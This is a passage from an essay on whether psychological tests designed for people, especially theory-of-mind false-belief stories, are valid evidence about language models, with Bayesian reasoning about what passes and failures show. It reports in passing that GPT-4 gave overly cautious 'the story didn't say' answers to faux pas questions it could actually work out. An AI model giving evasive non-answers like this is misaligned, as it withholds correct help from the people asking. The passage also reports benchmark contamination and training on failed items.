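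The more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. With only ten models, this is only an association, but a consistently applied mistake could explain it. A person who thinks that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will write them that way and then judge them correct. Conflicting answers therefore reveal an error, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

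### How far models make human mistakes

If models misread things in the same ways people do, an exam designed for people should also work for models. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in simple cause-and-effect problems led people and models to make similar mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a small model, matched individual people's answers as closely as people's answers matched each other.

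*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared how people and language models recall strings of digits. Of the models' wrong answers under one set of instructions, 87 per cent had the right number of digits, compared with 55 per cent of people's. The models often repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. So when a person and a model fail the same item, a tester can't assume that they failed for the same reason.

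Agreement can also weaken when the wording changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's and language models' moral ratings of short scenarios. On published scenarios, the ratings were nearly identical. When the researchers reworded the scenarios, people changed many of their ratings, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed theirs much less, so the two groups agreed much less than before. Testing only the published scenarios would have missed this difference.

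A test may therefore be valid for both people and models in one area but not in another, so researchers have to check each case. They have argued longest about tests of whether someone can tell what other people believe.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. A child who says that John will look in the basket has kept John's belief separate from the facts.

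In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to language models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 got 93 per cent right, about as well as a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* explains that, for a later version of the study, published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, like a six-year-old. Because the tasks were different, the lower score doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5.

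According to Kosinski, either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or psychologists need to reconsider tests they have used on children for decades.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, attacked both parts of the argument. He took a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and changed it so that she should no longer be fooled. He then checked how likely GPT-3.5 was to write that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

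| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None, so "chocolate" is correct | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it's popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Mark had moved the cat out of the basket himself, but the model gave a 99 per cent probability that he thinks it is in the basket. Its answers also depended on details unrelated to anyone's beliefs. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" when the prompt asked what Sam is delighted to eat. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, apparently because Ullman had typed an extra space.

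Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind. He expected later models to pass his altered stories too, so he argued that even then we should hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

Part of his argument is that failures should count for more than they do in an average score. A machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but completely fails at 213 × 261 has presumably memorised the small ones, so we shouldn't say it is 99 per cent of the way to multiplication. The argument is convincing as long as someone who has the ability being tested would get the failed question right.

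Ullman also argues that we should start by strongly doubting that a model has theory of mind, because people see minds everywhere, even in the wind. That tendency is a good reason to distrust our impression of a friendly chatbot but a weaker reason to distrust a test score, since our sympathy for GPT-3.5 doesn't affect whether it wrote "basket" or "box".

His reply to Kosinski's dilemma is more important. We judge minds by what we know about how they produce answers, as well as by the answers themselves. For example, nobody feels rude for ignoring a message that wishes them a nice day if they know it is recorded. A test can therefore be valid for children but not for models, since children learn from far less language and their minds probably work differently. The same point applies to vocabulary tests, and Kosinski's dilemma doesn't account for it.

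### When people fail the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tried similar changes on 757 people, who failed half of the altered stories. GPT models also did badly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that the changes affected people too, but point out that the models did significantly worse. The altered stories therefore revealed a difference between people and models, but if a single failure showed that GPT-3.5 lacked theory of mind, it would show the same about many people.

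Strachan and colleagues compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on five standard tests. The people and the models all scored nearly perfectly on the usual false-belief stories. GPT-4 outscored people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining odd social behaviour. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, which was the only test on which Llama 2 outscored people.

In one faux pas story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, although Jill has only just bought them. The correct answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is "no", but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually answered that the story didn't say. Only 2 of their 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It had failed the original question because its answers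 were too cautious, not because it couldn't work out what the speaker knew.

Llama 2's high score was just as misleading. The correct answer to the original question was always "no", so a model could score well by always assuming the speaker didn't know. When the researchers wrote versions in which the speaker seemed to know, people and GPT-4 changed their answers, but Llama 2 did not clearly distinguish these from versions that gave no hint. On the original test, Llama 2 scored above people and GPT-4 scored below them, but neither score reflected how well the model could judge what a speaker knew.

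A false-belief story may not demand the same thing of a person and a model, even if both answer correctly. A child finds it difficult because she knows where the cat is and has to set that aside to predict what John will do. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no point of view of its own may have nothing to set aside. Its correct answer would then be evidence that it can track what John saw, but not that it can set aside a belief of its own.

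Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" it. People who say that models have it usually mean that the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it usually mean that models don't arrive at their answers as people do. The paper compares a model that passes theory-of-mind tests to a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own head, but the robot would not recognise itself.

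Hu and colleagues prefer to test whether a machine reaches the answer the way people do. That standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about how people do it. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or rely on visible cues. The standard could also exclude a method that works just as well as ours. The robot is a poor mind-reader because its rule works in only one situation, and testing it in others would be enough to show that.

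### Newer results

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with public weights by comparing the probabilities they gave to the object's old and new locations, without asking them a question. The best model was right 74.5 per cent of the time and people about 82.7 per cent. So even adults fall well short of perfect on some versions of a task that psychologists use with small children.

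The same method can help test whether people's theory of mind comes from language alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that it might, if the word patterns a model has learned fully predicted people's answers. The patterns predicted some of the answers, but what the character knew also affected people's answers in a way that none of the 41 models accounted for, though a better model might.

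Recognising a familiar story helps less in strategy games, which also give each player something to gain. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In one, a worker decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tried to anticipate how the worker would react to its choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people tested, while several weaker models did worse.

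The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth to each opponent and outperformed 184 people. This is much better evidence than another story about a cat, because a fixed strategy that beats one opponent won't beat the next. But people had only three seconds to choose each move, while GPT-5 could reason before answering and had the earlier moves in its prompt. The result shows that the model can anticipate an opponent, but not that it would beat people who had as much time and a written record.

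Another result from the inspection game also shows that a higher score need not reflect a better grasp of the opponent. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice and then played the best reply to that prediction, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Players who switched more often generally earned more, so Gemini may have improved simply because it became harder to exploit.

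### What a pass and a failure are worth

Suppose that before a test, we think it equally likely that the person or machine taking it understands the subject or doesn't. Write *U* for understanding. After a pass, the probability of understanding is

$$P(U\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid U)}{P(\text{pass}\mid U)+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }U)}$$

The calculation after a failure uses the chances of failing instead of the chances of passing. The numbers below are invented. A person who understands passes nine times out of ten, and one who doesn't passes one time in twenty. A machine without understanding passes much more often than a person without it, because the machine can use shortcuts. In the last row, a machine that understands also sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to understanding, as GPT-4 did when it was too cautious about Lisa.

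| Who takes the test | Chance of a pass with understanding | Chance of a pass without it | Understands, given a pass | Understands, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| A machine with shortcuts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| A machine with shortcuts and irrelevant failures | 0.7 | 0.6 | 54% | 43% |

The same passing score can therefore be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a machine. This involves no prejudice against machines, since we would also discount a person's score if we knew she had seen the questions beforehand.

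The second row also supports Ullman's view that failures can count for more than passes. A pass multiplies the odds of understanding by only 1.5, while a failure divides them by 4, because shortcuts help a machine without understanding to pass but nothing makes a machine with understanding fail more often. In the last row, where something does make a machine with understanding fail more often, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and a failure divides them by about 1.3, so neither should change our minds much.

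Sceptics who say that a test is no evidence of whether a machine understands must discount its failures as well as its passes. A machine that is equally likely to pass with or without understanding is also equally likely to fail either way. A sceptic can't dismiss GPT-4's high score on irony because the tests were made for people and then cite its low score on faux pas as proof that it can't work out what people are thinking. To discount passes more than failures, the sceptic has to show that a machine with understanding would rarely fail.

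Whenever defenders blame a machine's failure on something irrelevant, they also admit that a machine with understanding is less likely to pass. This makes a failure less damaging, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding. Between the second and third rows, the figure for a pass falls from 60 to 54 per cent.

Ullman's initial scepticism is separate from how strongly a pass counts as evidence. If we start by giving understanding a 10 per cent probability, a pass raises it to 67 per cent on the terms in the first row, but only to 14 per cent on those in the second. It may be reasonable both to start low and to give a pass little weight, but someone who starts low because machines use shortcuts shouldn't then give the pass less weight for the same reason.

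Weak evidence can also add up. Starting from even odds, passing ten tests like the one in the second row raises the probability that a machine understands to about 98 per cent if each test would need a different shortcut, but only to 60 per cent if a single shortcut works on all ten. Passing ten different kinds of test is therefore much better evidence of understanding than correctly answering a thousand questions of one kind.

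### Reasons for a separate standard, and what would remove them

Many tests are online, and models learn from online text. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem: developers train a model on each question it fails, so it gradually comes to pass the test without getting better at the task. It would be like teaching someone to multiply by giving them a list of the problems they got wrong, with the correct answers.

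Researchers can rule out memorised answers by writing new questions after training has finished and testing a version of the model that no longer changes. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the published tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on them, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation of its scores. Ullman chose not to publish a method for producing more altered stories, because models could learn from those too. People also practise on old exam papers, so anyone who discounts a model's score because of memorised answers should also discount the score of a student who practised this way, to whatever extent the practice helped.

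New questions don't rule out a shortcut that works on them too. Llama 2's tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know would have produced correct answers on any number of new stories about tactless visitors. To rule out a suspected shortcut, researchers need questions on which it gives the wrong answer, such as the stories they wrote in which the speaker did know. The game against changing opponents is a similar test. Nobody can rule out every possible shortcut in either machines or people, and a critic should be able to say which one they suspect.

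The most general reason is that people have similar brains and grow up in similar ways, so what we know about the links between one person's abilities is a good guide to the next person's. Turing's polite convention lets us skip checking these links in everyone we meet. Millière and Rathkopf note that psychological experiments also rest on many assumptions about how people typically work, which we can't simply extend to language models.

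For most purposes, biology matters only because it makes a link between test scores and other skills likely. Researchers could test for that link in models by giving many of them a bar exam and then having each one interview simulated clients, handle a long case and respond when a witness changes her story. If exam scores predicted performance on these tasks as well in models as in people, the exam would be just as valid for models, even though they have no brains. Otherwise, researchers would learn which skills the scores don't reliably predict in models.

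That study would not satisfy someone who thinks understanding is a conscious experience that only a brain, or something very like one, can produce. They would need a well-supported theory of which physical systems are conscious before they could treat a machine's pass the same as a person's.
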